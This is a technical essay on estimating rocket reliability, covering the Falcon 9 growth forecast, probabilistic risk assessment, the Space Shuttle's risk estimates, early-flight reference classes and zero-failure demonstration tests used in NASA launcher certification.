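In *A Bayesian Approach to Reliability Growth Modeling Using the SpaceX Falcon 9*, Everett and Dezfuli (2016) used a power law to examine how likely Falcon 9 was to become reliable enough to meet NASA's goal for crew safety. NASA wanted companies carrying its astronauts to keep the probability of loss of crew during ascent to 1 in 1,000 or less. Dezfuli worked at NASA and Everett at a contractor, but they state that the paper is not an official NASA position.

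If the escape system saves the crew in 85% of rocket failures, the rocket's failure probability must be no more than 0.67%, a reliability of about 99.3%.

The paper set the failure probability of flight n to p₁ · n⁻ˢ, where p₁ is the value for the first flight and s is the growth slope. This probability falls less steeply at first than under the Crow formula. With p₁ = 0.5 and s = 0.5, it is 0.05 on flight 100 instead of 0.025. The prior for p₁ was uniform from 0 to 1. The prior for s was triangular from −0.5 to 1, with its peak at 0.45. That choice drew on the NIST range and on fitted values of 0.41 for the space shuttle and 0.50 for both the Atlas V and Delta IV rockets.

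The data were 18 successes followed by one failure. On flight 19, in June 2015, a strut inside the second stage's oxygen tank broke and released a bottle of high-pressure helium, which burst the tank. The results for later flights were:

| Flight | Expected reliability | Chance of 99.3% or better |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 93.8% | 3% |
| 40 | 95% | 6% |

Everett and Dezfuli concluded that the rocket was very unlikely to support the 1-in-1,000 target within a reasonable number of flights. Even if it never failed again, its expected reliability would not reach 99.3% until flight 129.

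The growth in this forecast was an assumption built into the prior and was not detected in the flight data. The flight data alone gave a best-fit slope of −0.035, which implies that the rocket was getting slightly less reliable, because its only failure was on its latest flight. The paper reasonably attributed the timing of this single failure to chance, since other launchers had generally improved and SpaceX was correcting the fault.

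Falcon 9 then passed flight 129 without another failure in flight, which the paper had called unlikely. Its next in-flight failure came in July 2024, after more than 260 consecutive successes. By 30 November 2026 it had flown 707 times. Of the 688 flights after the forecast, one had failed, a frequency of 0.15%. This count leaves out a rocket that exploded on the launch pad in September 2016 while SpaceX was preparing an engine test. The explosion destroyed the customer's satellite, so an insurer would count two losses.

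The paper's formula and priors gave roughly a one in eight chance of no failures from flight 20 through flight 128, and a little under a one in ten chance of at most one failure in all 688 flights. The record was therefore within the range the forecast allowed, though at the good end. The central estimate was much too pessimistic over the long run. It is harder to tell whether it was wrong about flight 40, because the 21 successes on flights 20 to 40 were only about two and a half times as likely with a failure probability of 0.67% as with one of 5%.

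The National Research Council is sceptical of long forecasts like this. Its panel did not support using growth models to predict future reliability without comprehensive validation, and it expected validation to show regularly that the models could not predict reliability "past the very near future". It had fewer objections to using them to plan a test programme or track its progress, provided the models' assumptions held.

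### Improvement or better information

A rocket's estimated failure probability can fall with every successful flight even if nobody has improved the rocket. Cross and Vesely give a table for a hypothetical new launcher whose estimated failure probability falls from 0.134 before its first flight to 0.013 after ten successes, which they describe as a vehicle maturing. Updating a beta prior with a mean of 0.134 and the weight of about 1.1 flights on those successes, assuming a constant failure probability, reproduces every number in the table. The same estimates would therefore be justified if the rocket had been reliable from the start.

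The Everett and Dezfuli analysis shows both effects. In the scenario with no failures through flight 128, the estimated reliability rises for later flights, but the estimate for flight 20 also rises, from 93.8% to 98.1%. Later engineering work could not have changed flight 20, so its estimate rises because the later successes are evidence that the rocket was already more reliable than forecast.

In data from many vehicles, selection can also look like growth. The Aerospace Corporation (2019), which predicts mission success for US national security launches, identifies growth as one of the most significant factors in a record of more than 800 launches. In that record, 11 small launchers made a first flight and four of them failed, but only one small-launcher family had flown more than 20 times. Reliable rockets fly more often, so a low failure frequency on later flights partly reflects which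 rockets were still flying. To isolate growth, an analyst would have to follow the same vehicles from early flights to late ones.

Pooling new and mature vehicles can also hide growth, as it may have in the US record that Go and colleagues studied. *An Assessment of Launch Failures from 1989* (Dinkel and Hark, 2017) counted 142 failures in 2,309 launches worldwide, or 1 in 16, and found no dramatic improvement over nearly three decades.

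### When fixing faults lowers the failure probability

The failure rate falls only if testing or use exposes faults, engineers identify the real causes, and the repairs work without adding new faults. The design and the conditions of use must also stay similar enough for past results to apply.

Vulcan, the newest rocket of United Launch Alliance (ULA), met only some of these conditions. Nozzles on its solid-fuel boosters malfunctioned on flights two and four, although both payloads reached their planned orbits (Smith 2026, *Vulcan's Return-to-Flight Fails*). ULA then improved the nozzles. A ground test of a booster in April was successful (Spaceflight Now 2026, *ULA confirms successful solid rocket booster test as Vulcan anomaly investigation continues*). On flight five, in November 2026, the boosters seem to have worked normally, according to ULA's *Vulcan Leo 1 updates* (2026), but the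 vehicle lost performance just after liftoff and never reached orbit. Wall (2026), in *ULA traces Vulcan Centaur rocket failure to 'inadequate fuel supply'*, reports that too little propellant reached the first-stage engines, for reasons still under investigation.

The nozzle repair apparently worked, but the next flight still failed. If the analyst counts all three malfunctions, the average number of flights per fault was 2 after flight two, 2 after flight four and 1.7 after flight five. Three points are far too few to fit a slope, but they show no sign of reliability growth. If the analyst counts only lost missions, there was one failure in five flights, and it came on the latest flight, as with Falcon 9 in 2015.

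Repairs can also be partial, so some growth models assign each one a fix effectiveness factor, the share of a fault's failure probability that the repair removes. In the earlier example, a repair that is 80% effective would reduce the common fault's contribution from 20% to 4%. An analyst who considered only that fault would put the rocket's failure probability at 4%, but the twenty unseen faults bring it to 21%. The National Research Council warns that projections which ignore unobserved faults are too optimistic. It adds that the effectiveness factors are usually experts' judgements, which weakens a projection as evidence that a system meets its target.

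A change of environment can make the observed failure rate rise even as faults are fixed. Engineers may test a system in the cold, fix what fails, and then find that it fails more often in the heat, although it now has fewer faults. Adding functions can also raise the failure rate if the new parts are less reliable than the old ones.

Rocket designs change often enough to affect reliability growth. Morse, Putney and Fragola studied the Centaur, an upper stage with a long flight history, in *Reliability growth and the caveats of averaging*. Its overall failure frequency understated the risk of the earliest launches by a factor of almost 10 and overstated that of the latest by a factor of more than 3. When they analyzed the configurations separately, they found that each had its own growth curve and that design changes had caused a number of the failures. The family's smooth improvement was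 an average of several curves that each started again at a higher failure probability.

An upgrade usually resets only part of the curve, because much of the hardware stays the same. The rocket with λ = 0.5 and β = 0.5 has a failure probability of 2.5% after 100 flights. Suppose its maker then adds a new upper stage that has a 10% chance of failing on its first flight and improves with the same β. If the risk from everything else is still 2.5%, the next flight has a failure probability of about 12%, roughly the same as on flight five. By the new stage's tenth flight, the rocket's failure probability has fallen to 4%.

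The Falcon 9 forecast crossed such a boundary. Flight 20 was the first of the more powerful Full Thrust version, and SpaceX introduced another major version, Block 5, in 2018. The FAA's draft guidance would treat each as a new vehicle. Everett and Dezfuli used a single curve for the whole sequence, arguing that it captured the overall trend without modelling each change. If these upgrades increased the risk, the increase was too small or too brief to cause a failure on the early flights of either version. The upgrades may also have removed more faults than they added, which a model with automatic resets would not capture.

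Many launchers never fly enough for the flat part of the curve to matter. Mattenberger, Leszczynski and colleagues (2012), in *Launch vehicle reliability growth*, point out that a rocket with a low flight rate may retire before it matures. A buyer comparing two designs should therefore compare their expected failures over the flights each will actually make. With β = 0.5, a rocket that starts with a 20% failure probability would have about 0.6 expected failures in ten flights, while one with a constant failure probability of 4% would have 0.4. The improving rocket is less likely to fail on each flight after the sixth, but its total expected failures only match the other rocket's after 25 launches.

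### How far ground tests can replace flights

If ground tests found the same faults as flights, a company could get through the steep part of the curve before launching anything. Cross and Vesely allow something like this by crediting good assurance work as if it were flight experience. The credit is reasonable for faults that the work could expose, but not for those that appear only when the whole vehicle flies.

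Suppose a rocket has a 30% chance of failing because of faults that ground tests can reveal and, independently, a 20% chance of failing because of faults that appear only in flight. The probability that its first flight fails is 44%. If a hundred ground tests lower the 30% to about 1.5%, following a growth curve with β = 0.5, the first-flight failure probability falls to 21%. More ground testing cannot bring it below 20%, even though the test record would show excellent growth.

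The size of that untested share varies between systems, and engineers can't determine it from the ground tests themselves. Separation problems, which accounted for 31% of the US launch failures that Dinkel and Hark examined, are a likely contributor, because engineers can fire a separation mechanism on the ground but can't easily reproduce the loads, vibration and near-vacuum of a real ascent. Cross and Vesely likewise attribute some early failures to limited testing of entire vehicles.

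Test conditions affect measured reliability even when engineers can test the whole system. The National Research Council reports that laboratory tests early in development can give a considerably longer time between failures than later field tests. To allow for this, one planning curve in its review has a goal of 90 hours between failures in development tests but an expected value of only 81 in the first operational test. That 10% margin is a planning assumption for equipment that the army can run for hundreds of hours under fairly realistic conditions, so it would be a poor guide to a rocket whose first full test is its first launch.

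### When the first failure ends the programme

Growth models assume that a programme continues after each failure. But a company with little money may not be able to pay for a second rocket, and an agency may cancel a crewed vehicle after losing a crew. The low failure rates predicted for later flights are of little use to a programme that would end at its first failure. With λ = 0.5 and β = 0.5, half of such programmes would end on their first flight, and only 16% would complete ten flights without a failure.

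Those survivors would not necessarily have an 8% failure probability by flight ten, either. The formula lowers p with every flight, even if nothing has failed and no one has changed the design, and the National Research Council lists this as a theoretical problem with the power law. If ten flights have produced no failures or anomalies and engineers have changed nothing, the vehicle is no better than it was on flight one, and a Bayesian update with a constant p describes the evidence more accurately than a growth curve.

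When a failure in use is unacceptable, a programme has to improve reliability by learning from failures it can accept: broken components on a test stand, lost prototypes, failed uncrewed flights, and faults that the vehicle survives. Vulcan's nozzle malfunctions, for example, exposed a weakness without causing the loss of a mission. This approach works to the extent that fatal faults produce some warning signs beforehand.

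No one noticed any warning before a strut on Falcon 9 broke at about a fifth of its certified load. SpaceX had used the same type of strut on every earlier flight, and photographs from the rocket's assembly showed no visible flaw. The company later tested thousands of similar struts and found several that failed well below their rating. With so few defective struts, testing a few dozen before the first flight would probably have found nothing wrong.

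## Probabilistic risk assessment: adding up the failures of the parts

A rocket that has never flown usually contains valves, batteries and engines that have track records on other machines. Probabilistic risk assessment (PRA) estimates the failure probability of the whole vehicle from those of its parts. The analyst lists the ways a flight could go wrong, works out which combinations of part failures would cause each one, and combines the probabilities of those failures.

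### Event trees and fault trees

An event tree starts with something going wrong and branches wherever a safeguard could work or fail. Suppose the engine of a crewed rocket loses thrust during ascent. The flight computer has a 95% chance of detecting the problem in time, and if it does, the escape system has a 90% chance of pulling the capsule clear. The crew's chance of surviving the engine failure is therefore 0.95 × 0.90 = 85.5%, and the chance of loss of crew is 14.5%.

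To find the risk per flight, the analyst also needs the probability that the engine loses thrust, and calculates it with a fault tree. The tree starts with the unwanted event and traces it back through its possible causes to parts with known failure probabilities. Suppose the engine loses thrust if its pump breaks or its valves lose power. The pump breaks on 0.6% of flights. Either of two batteries can power the valves, and each battery fails on 2% of flights.

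The valves lose power only if both batteries fail, so the analyst multiplies: 0.02 × 0.02 = 0.0004. The engine loses thrust if either the pump or the power fails, which has a probability of

1 − (1 − 0.006) × (1 − 0.0004) = 0.0064

Multiplying this by 14.5% gives a probability of loss of crew of 0.00093, or about 1 in 1,080 flights.

NASA's assessment of the Space Shuttle combined the two kinds of tree in the same way on a much larger scale. Almost 200 engineers, astronauts, analysts and managers contributed to it, according to *2009 Space Shuttle Probabilistic Risk Assessment Overview* by Hamlin, Canga and colleagues. In the 2006 version, only 14% of the risk of losing the vehicle and crew began during re-entry, but more than two thirds of it took effect then, because debris damage from earlier in the flight might destroy the vehicle only on the way down. That delay left time to respond.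 The 2009 version gave credit for inspecting and repairing the heat shield in orbit and for rescuing the crew, which lowered the estimated risk during re-entry from about 1 in 100 to 1 in 159. Like a count of past failures, the assessment supplies a value of p, but it also shows where in the flight a repair would help.

### Backups that fail together

Multiplying the two battery probabilities assumed that the batteries fail independently. In a common-cause failure, one cause disables several parts at once. Both batteries might come from the same bad batch, or the same vibration might shake both loose.

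A simple correction assumes that some share of each battery's failures comes from causes that disable both. With a share of 10%, the probability of losing power is

0.1 × 0.02 + (0.9 × 0.02)² = 0.0023

which is almost six times the first answer. Adding a third battery barely helps. If the batteries were independent, it would lower the probability of losing power from 0.0004 to 0.000008, a factor of 50. With the common cause, the probability falls only from 0.0023 to 0.0020. The designer would do better to add a different kind of power source, or to put the second battery in another part of the rocket.

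The effect is larger when the shared cause also disables a later safeguard. If the same two batteries run the computer that triggers the escape system, every loss of power kills the crew. The probability of loss of crew is then about 1 in 310, more than three times the original estimate, although no part has become less reliable.

Common-cause failures were two of the ten most likely ways of losing the Shuttle in the 2009 assessment. One was a failure of the whole electrical power system in orbit, at 1 in 5,510. The other was a failure of the auxiliary power units, which drove the hydraulics, during re-entry, at 1 in 7,350. The 2006 version had put the second probability at 1 in 13,000, and it roughly doubled when the analysts re-examined the general data on such failures and updated it with the Shuttle's own. These probabilities are hard to estimate because machines with several backups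 rarely lose all of them at once.

### The Space Shuttle's estimates

The Shuttle flew 135 times between 1981 and 2011 and lost two crews. Estimates of its failure probability ranged from about 1 in 10 to 1 in 100,000.

NASA designed the Shuttle without much risk analysis. According to *The Challenger tragedy was caused by an Apollo mistake, terminating risk analysis*, early estimates of Apollo's risk were so high that the agency stopped making them to avoid alarming the public, and it continued to avoid risk analysis for the Shuttle.

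In January 1986, Challenger broke up during the Shuttle's 25th flight. That June, the presidential commission's report on the accident included an appendix by the physicist Richard Feynman, *Personal Observations on Reliability of Shuttle*. It compared NASA estimates of the chance of losing the vehicle and crew. Working engineers put the chance at roughly 1 in 100, and managers put it at 1 in 100,000. If the managers were right, NASA could launch a Shuttle every day for 300 years and expect to lose only one.

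The range safety officer had estimated the risk more directly, by counting 121 failures in nearly 2,900 flights of solid-fuel rockets, or about 1 in 25. Feynman considered 1 in 50 more reasonable for mature rockets and thought that special care might bring it below 1 in 100. The Shuttle had two such boosters, which doubled the risk. NASA officials objected that these were uncrewed rockets and that, for a crewed vehicle, "the probability of mission success is necessarily very close to 1.0". Feynman wondered whether they meant that the probability was close to 1 or that it ought to be.

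People disagreed just as widely about the main engines. NASA management put the probability of failure at 1 in 100,000, engineers at Rocketdyne, the manufacturer, at 1 in 10,000, and engineers at NASA's Marshall center at 1 in 300, while an independent consultant thought 1 or 2 in 100 reasonable. Feynman made his own rough calculation from the engines' record of about 16 serious failures in 250,000 seconds of running, 13 in the first half and three in the second. He guessed that the next 250,000 seconds, or 500 missions for one engine, would bring at least one more surprise. This implied a risk of 1 in 500 per engine per mission, and he added the risk from problems engineers knew about but had not solved.

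He also objected to how officials interpreted near misses. On an earlier flight, hot gas had eroded one of a booster's O-ring seals to a depth of one-third of its radius. In an experiment, a ring had failed only when cut one full radius deep, so officials claimed a safety factor of three. But the designers had not meant the seals to erode at all. Feynman took the erosion as a sign that nobody fully understood the joint, so the next flight might erode a seal three times as deeply. An analyst who counted such flights as plain successes would have lowered the estimate of p while the warnings were accumulating.

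The table lists these figures and adds others from Benjamin, Dezfuli and Everett's *Developing Probabilistic Safety Performance Margins for Unknown and Underappreciated Risks*, from Hamlin and colleagues, and from Scientific American's *Editor's Commentary*. *Editor's Commentary* gives the estimate NASA was using when it lost Columbia in 2003.

| Date | Estimate per flight | What it measures |
|---|---|---|
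| 1982 | 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 10,000 | Loss of crew, from a contractor's engineering judgement |
| 1983 | 1 in 35 | Loss of crew, from a second contractor who relied more on failure data |
| 1986 | 1 in 100 | Loss of vehicle and crew, according to working engineers |
| 1986 | 1 in 100,000 | Loss of vehicle and crew, according to management |
| 1995 | 1 in 131 | Loss of crew, from a PRA of ascent and landing that covered the propulsion and three orbiter systems |
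| 1998 | 1 in 234 | Loss of crew, from a similar unpublished analysis |
| 2003 | 1 in 145 | Failure on any given mission, as stated by NASA |
| 2006 | 1 in 67 | Loss of vehicle and crew between liftoff and landing, from a full PRA |
| 2009 | 1 in 85 | The same, after safety improvements |
| 2011 | 1 in 12 | Loss of vehicle and crew on the first flight, in hindsight |
| 2011 | about 1 in 10 | Loss of vehicle and crew on the flights up to Challenger, in hindsight |

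The hindsight figures come from Hamlin (2011), in *Shuttle Risk Progression*. She took the final PRA, which included what NASA had learned in 30 years, and applied it to the Shuttle as it was on earlier flights. The risk hardly improved over the first 25 flights, because nobody was working on its main causes. It then fell in steps, mostly after the two accidents, by almost a factor of ten in all. But Benjamin and colleagues report that the risk rose by about 80% when a federal directive led NASA to stop using Freon to apply the external tank's insulating foam, and more debris began to hit the orbiter.

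The Shuttle's record up to Challenger can't confirm the hindsight figure, because one loss in 25 flights has a probability of about 20% whether the risk per flight is 1 in 10 or 1 in 100. The record is strong evidence against the managers' figure of 1 in 100,000, which would make one loss in 25 flights about a 1 in 4,000 event. The case for 1 in 10 over 1 in 100 therefore depends on the later model. That model implies an average of 2.5 losses in the first 25 flights, more than the one that occurred, but there would still be one or no losses about 27% of the time.

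Hamlin and colleagues point out that their estimate of 1 in 85 agrees well with the Shuttle's record at the time, two losses in 129 flights, or about 1 in 65. This agreement is a weak test of the method because the analysts had used the Shuttle's own failures to set some of the inputs, and the model reflected the lessons of both accidents.

### What the trees leave out

Even a careful PRA done just before the Challenger accident would have been too optimistic. Benjamin and colleagues estimated the error by removing from the final model what NASA had learned from the two accidents. A detailed PRA would have put the risk of Challenger's last flight at roughly 1 in 50, and the actual risk was about five times that. Before the 87th flight, the actual risk was still about three times what a PRA would have shown.

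Both accidents involved parts that affected each other in ways the designers had not intended. Hot gas escaping past a booster's seal struck the external tank, and foam from the tank hit the orbiter's wing. An analyst builds a fault tree largely from how a system is supposed to work, with the battery powering the valve and the valve feeding the engine. Foam has no function that involves the wing, so a diagram of functions does not connect them. Tests of separate subsystems also tend to miss such interactions. NASA knew beforehand that O-rings could fail in the cold and that foam could damage the orbiter, but underestimated both dangers.

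A PRA also describes a vehicle whose early faults have been fixed. Its failure rates come from parts in established use, whereas a new rocket may have a faulty design, a badly installed part or a flaw that appears only when the whole vehicle flies. For 19 launch systems that entered service between 1957 and 1999, Benjamin and colleagues found that about 28% of the first few launches failed to reach orbit, compared with 7% over the long term. A PRA that correctly estimated the long-term failure rate would have underestimated the early rate by a factor of four.

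Guarro (2018), in *Launch Vehicle Reliability and Risk Metrics*, compared the usual calculations with The Aerospace Corporation's launch records. US launch companies mostly calculate "design reliability", which assumes that the design contains no errors and that parts fail only at random. Much of their data comes from handbooks based on cars and other ground equipment. These calculations typically gave failure probabilities between 1 in 2,000 and 1 in 200. In 597 launches since 1981, component failures had caused the loss of 37 rockets, or about 1 in 16. Errors in design or production had caused the overwhelming majority of these failures, and investigators had classed none as random.

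None of the 597 launches had a known random failure. If none of the few unexplained failures was random either, the 95% upper limit on the probability of a random failure is 0.5%, or 1 in 200, which is the top of the range the companies had predicted. So the handbook calculations may have been accurate about random failures, but these are a small part of the risk, and it was a mistake to treat the result as the rocket's failure probability.

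Nuclear power is a similar case. The 1975 Reactor Safety Study, the first modern PRA, estimated one core melt in 20,000 years of reactor operation. The conference version of the paper on margins (Benjamin, Dezfuli and Everett, 2014) counts three in about 15,000 reactor-years, four times the estimated rate. Only the Fukushima accident came from a kind of risk the study had modelled, and counting it alone gives a rate of one in 15,000, which is close to the estimate. The comparison is rough, because the study was about American reactors and two of the three accidents happened elsewhere.

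Guarro suggests calculating the missing part from the chance of human error:

P(failure from an error) = P(someone makes a critical error) × P(every check misses it)

If a team has a 50% chance of making a critical error and its inspections and tests would catch 90% of such errors, the rocket has a 5% chance of failing for this reason. A company can use the errors its inspectors find at each stage of production to estimate both the chance of an error and the share caught. The share caught is much harder to estimate, because an error that escapes every check does not appear in the company's records until the rocket fails.

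Benjamin and colleagues instead propose adding a margin of between one and nine times the calculated risk, depending on the programme. The ratio of margin to calculated risk is about 1 for a rocket built from familiar technology under little time pressure, and about 4 for one with new technology, a tight schedule and a rigid hierarchy. With a ratio of 4, a calculated risk of 1 in 500 becomes 1 in 100. The evidence behind each ratio is thin. The value of 1 comes from the Delta rocket, 2 mostly from Atlas, 4 mainly from the Shuttle, and 9 from the Soviet Molniya and Soyuz rockets. Most of these launchers never had a PRA, so the "known" part of their early risk is also inferred from their flight records.

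### Rebuilding the estimate from early failures

The NASA analysts Cross and Vesely keep the part-by-part structure of a PRA but take their failure rates from the first two flights of new vehicles. The 10% reference class for experienced developers comes from the same sample, which had 15 failures in 151 flights (90% confidence interval for the failure rate: 1 in 16 to 1 in 7). Developers counted as experienced if they had at least five successful launches.

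An average over 151 flights doesn't reflect how complicated a particular rocket is. Cross and Vesely therefore assigned each of the 15 failures to a type of part, then divided the number of failures for each type by the number of such parts that had flown. They applied these rates to a hypothetical two-stage rocket with three first-stage engines, two solid boosters and two upper-stage engines.

| Part | Failures / number flown | Failure probability of one | Number on the rocket | Failure probability of all |
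|---|---|---|---|---|
| Avionics | 2 / 151 | 1.3% | 1 | 1.3% |
| First-stage liquid engine | 2 / 203 | 1.0% | 3 | 2.9% |
| Solid rocket motor | 1 / 161 | 0.6% | 2 | 1.2% |
| Upper-stage liquid engine | 3 / 148 | 2.0% | 2 | 4.0% |
| Stage separation | 3 / 220 | 1.4% | 1 | 1.4% |
| Fairing separation | 3 / 149 | 2.0% | 1 | 2.0% |
| Steering of an engine or motor | 1 / 512 | 0.2% | 7 | 1.4% |

The flight succeeds only if every part works, so the failure probability is one minus the product of the success probabilities:

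p = 1 − (0.987 × 0.971 × 0.988 × 0.960 × 0.986 × 0.980 × 0.986) = 0.134

This is higher than the overall 10% because the hypothetical rocket has more parts that can fail than the average vehicle in the sample.

Each rate is based on one to three failures. With one fewer upper-stage engine failure in the record, the total would be 12.2%. The product also assumes that parts fail independently. Common causes of failure make backups less reliable than this assumption implies, but they have the opposite effect here because this rocket needs all three first-stage engines. If engines of the same design tend to fail together, their failures fall on fewer flights, and three engines are not much riskier than one. Multiplying by the number of engines may therefore exaggerate how much riskier a complicated rocket is than a simple one.

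### Credit for flights that never happened

The 13.4% applies to a rocket with nothing special in its favour. Cross and Vesely lower it by treating proven parts and good assurance work (the inspections, tests and reviews meant to find faults before launch) as if they were successful flights. In their example, the solid motors, the upper-stage engines and the steering for both have a good record on other rockets, so each gets five flights of credit. The failure probability of one upper-stage engine falls from 2.0% to 0.25%, and that of one solid motor from 0.62% to 0.17%. The first-stage engines, avionics and separation systems are new and get no credit. The total falls from 0.134 to 0.090. (The published sum seems to give credit to three steering units where the text describes four. With four, the total would be 0.088.)

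An analyst can also give the rocket as a whole credit for its assurance programme. The analyst gives no credit for an average programme and ten flights for one that finds and corrects every hidden fault. For programmes in between, the analyst judges how much credit is appropriate and documents the reasons.

The method depends heavily on that judgement, because the first few flights of credit make a large difference. The published estimates discussed earlier, under reliability growth, match a prior with the weight of only about 1.1 flights. The new operators' rockets in the FAA's draft suggested a weight nearer 3.5 flights. The table compares the two weights using the same starting estimate.

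| Flights of credit | Published estimate | With a prior worth 3.5 flights |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 13.4% | 13.4% |
| 1 | 7.0% | 10.4% |
| 2 | 4.8% | 8.5% |
| 5 | 2.4% | 5.5% |
| 10 | 1.3% | 3.5% |

If this rocket would cause one casualty per thousand failures, as in the earlier examples, credit for a single flight would bring it within the 10% limit on the published scale, but not with the heavier prior. The example is plausible because Cross and Vesely trace the method to work on range safety, which protects the public during launches.

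Cross and Vesely give no evidence that five flights is the right credit for a good assurance programme, or that programmes with more credit have fewer failures, so the number is an opinion until someone tests it. Someone could do this with Cross and Vesely's own data by having reviewers who do not know the results grade the assurance programme behind each of the 151 flights. If the scale is right, 75 flights whose programmes earned five flights of credit would include about two failures, and 75 whose programmes earned none would include about ten, a difference large enough to detect.

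The scale also lowers the estimate for good programmes but never raises it for bad ones, even though the 13.4% already reflects a mixture of both. If half the programmes received five flights of credit and the other half none, the average prediction would be 7.9%, well below the historical record.

Proven parts raise the same problem. Since many of the "new" vehicles in the sample reused existing hardware, the 2.0% failure rate for upper-stage engines is an average of new and proven designs. If half of those engines were proven and never failed, the rate for new ones was 4%. The method lowers the average for a proven engine but leaves it unchanged for a new one, so the total failure probability comes out too low. Cross and Vesely do warn analysts to allow for new technologies that may fail in ways nobody has seen.

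Their last step combines the early-flight estimate with an ordinary PRA:

p = (1 − f) × p₀ + f × pₑ

Here p₀ is the PRA's estimate for the mature vehicle and pₑ is the early-flight estimate without credit. The factor f is the share of the early risk that remains after credit. It is 1 with no credit and 0 for a fully mature design. Five flights of credit for an upper-stage engine give 0.12. If p₀ is 1 in 500 for a whole rocket, pₑ is 0.134 and f is 0.12, the estimated failure probability is 0.0178, or 1 in 56. The PRA contributes only a tenth of that, and would contribute half only if f were about 0.015. For a first flight, the estimate is therefore roughly the historical failure frequency multiplied by f, and a more detailed PRA would hardly change it.

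### Scoring the causes of failure

If human error causes most launch failures, an analyst might do better to assess the organisation. Williams, Ross and Nieberding developed a method for this in *A Prognostic Launch Vehicle Probability of Failure Assessment Methodology for Conceptual Systems*. They studied 54 failures and other serious incidents, mostly in spaceflight, and sorted the root causes into 12 categories, such as insufficient testing, engineering errors and poor communication. Hardware failures made up less than 9% of the causes, and a random part failure was the sole cause in only one case.

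They then scored each of 21 launch vehicle failures and problems from 0 to 1 in every category. The cases came from series with a total of 359 flights. An analyst scores a new vehicle in the same way, counts how many of the 21 cases had a lower total, and divides by 359 to estimate the failure probability. As a test, they scored the Centaur G-Prime upper stage from the papers of two 1983 design reviews and a book on the Centaur's history. Its total of 4.20 was higher than the totals of 16 cases, so the estimate was 16/359, or 4.46%. The stage later flew on the Titan IV rocket and failed once in 15 attempts, a rate of 6.67%.

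Williams and colleagues call this reasonable agreement, but one failure in 15 is compatible, at 95% confidence, with any failure probability from 0.2% to 32%, so almost any prediction would have agreed. The method also can't produce a figure above 21/359, or 5.85%, even for the Soviet N-1 Moon rocket, which has the highest scores in the data and failed on all four of its flights.

The ceiling exists because the calculation gives the share of all flights that failed with a lower score. A buyer wants to know how often vehicles with a given score fail, and finding that rate would require scoring the successful flights too. Williams and colleagues gave all 338 successful flights a zero without examining them, and they acknowledge that many would have scored higher.

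The predicted individual scores were less accurate than the total. The stage's one failure, in 1999, was among the 21 cases on which the method was based, and the scores for that failure were nearly the reverse of the predicted ones. Williams and colleagues say this is because a different government agency and a different company were responsible for the stage by then. The prediction had given software a score of zero, but the rocket tumbled out of control because someone had entered an exponent in the flight software as zero instead of one, and the checks had missed it.

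## Demonstration tests: how many successes prove a given reliability

A demonstration test uses only the system's own results, whereas reference classes, growth curves and risk assessments take some of their evidence from other vehicles, parts or people. The tester decides in advance how many trials to run and how many failures the system can have and still pass, usually zero. The method avoids arguments about priors but requires a great many trials.

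### The zero-failure formula

Suppose a customer wants evidence that a system's reliability, meaning its success probability 1 − p, is at least R. A system with a reliability of exactly R has a probability of Rⁿ of succeeding n times in a row, and a worse system has a smaller one. For the result to count as proof at confidence C, that probability must be no more than 1 − C:

Rⁿ ≤ 1 − C

Taking logarithms gives the number of consecutive successes needed, rounded up to a whole number:

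n = ln(1 − C) / ln(R)

This is the earlier confidence limit for a clean record, solved for n instead of p. If the plan allows one failure, n must instead satisfy

Rⁿ + n(1 − R)Rⁿ⁻¹ ≤ 1 − C

| Reliability to show | No failures, 50% confidence | No failures, 95% confidence | One failure, 95% confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 7 | 29 | 46 |
| 95% | 14 | 59 | 93 |
| 99% | 69 | 299 | 473 |
| 1 failure in 270 | 187 | 808 | 1,279 |
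| 1 failure in a million | 693,000 | 3.0 million | 4.7 million |

When p is small, showing that the failure probability is below p takes n trials without a failure, where n is about 3/p at 95% confidence and 0.7/p at 50%. Showing that it is below a limit a tenth as large therefore takes ten times as many trials. Lowering the confidence level from 95% to 50% cuts n by a factor of more than four, so a "demonstrated reliability" means little without a stated confidence level.

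NASA has set 1 in 270 as a limit on the probability of losing a crew, and no rocket flying today has a long enough record to show a failure probability that low. Falcon 9 has come closest. If all its versions count as one vehicle, its two in-flight failures in 707 flights put the 95% upper limit on its failure probability at about 0.9%, or 1 in 112. For some systems, each trial also destroys the product. Botts gives air-to-air missiles as an example of a system that may be too expensive to test many times. Analysts can shorten a test by using prior beliefs, but they then have to defend those beliefs.

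The tester has to decide how many failures to allow before starting. Suppose a company plans 299 trials with no failures allowed, has one failure, and then decides to continue to 473. A system with a reliability of exactly 99% can now pass with either no failures in 299 trials or one in 473, which raises its chance of passing from 5% to 7.6%. If engineers repair the fault before continuing, the later trials test a different system, so strictly the count starts again.

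A system can meet the reliability standard and still fail the test. A rocket with a 1 in 1,000 chance of failure per flight fails a tenth as often as a 99% standard allows, yet it has a 26% chance of failing at least once in 299 flights. To have a 95% chance of passing, it would need a failure probability of about 1 in 5,800. Customers who insist on high confidence are in effect asking for a product far better than the stated standard.

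### How NASA certifies commercial launchers

NASA relies on far fewer flights when choosing commercial rockets for uncrewed missions. A fact sheet from NASA (2023) sorts rockets into three risk categories and payloads into four classes, from A (lowest risk tolerance) to D (highest).

| Rocket category | Flight record | Payloads it can carry |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (high risk) | Little or none | Class D |
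| 2 (medium risk) | Limited, with 89% demonstrated reliability | Classes B, C and D |
| 3 (low risk) | Longer, with 95% demonstrated reliability | All classes |

Class A includes the James Webb Space Telescope and the Jupiter probe Europa Clipper. Class D payloads, such as the small storm-watching satellites of TROPICS, can also fly on rockets that NASA has not certified. TROPICS lost its first two satellites when an Astra rocket failed in 2022, and NASA launched the next four on two Electron rockets in 2023.

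The table's percentages come from the formula at 50% confidence. Six consecutive successes show a reliability of 89.1%. Showing at least 95% takes 14, which give 95.2%, because 13 give only 94.8%, so the option of 14 consecutive successful flights in NASA's launcher policy, NPD 8610.7D, follows from the formula. NASA (2008) last revised this policy in May 2023, and NASA's list of directives gives its end date as May 2028. NASA's *2026 Astrophysics Small Explorer (SMEX) Announcement of Opportunity Program Library Change Log* (2026) records a new edition of the payload classes in May 2026 but no successor to the launcher policy.

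Fourteen consecutive successful flights give 95% confidence only that a rocket's reliability is at least 81%, which is modest evidence for a payload that may have cost billions of dollars. A rocket that fails on one flight in ten has a 23% chance of succeeding on all of its first 14 flights. If any run of 14 successes counted, the same rocket would have a 55% chance of achieving one in its first 28 flights.

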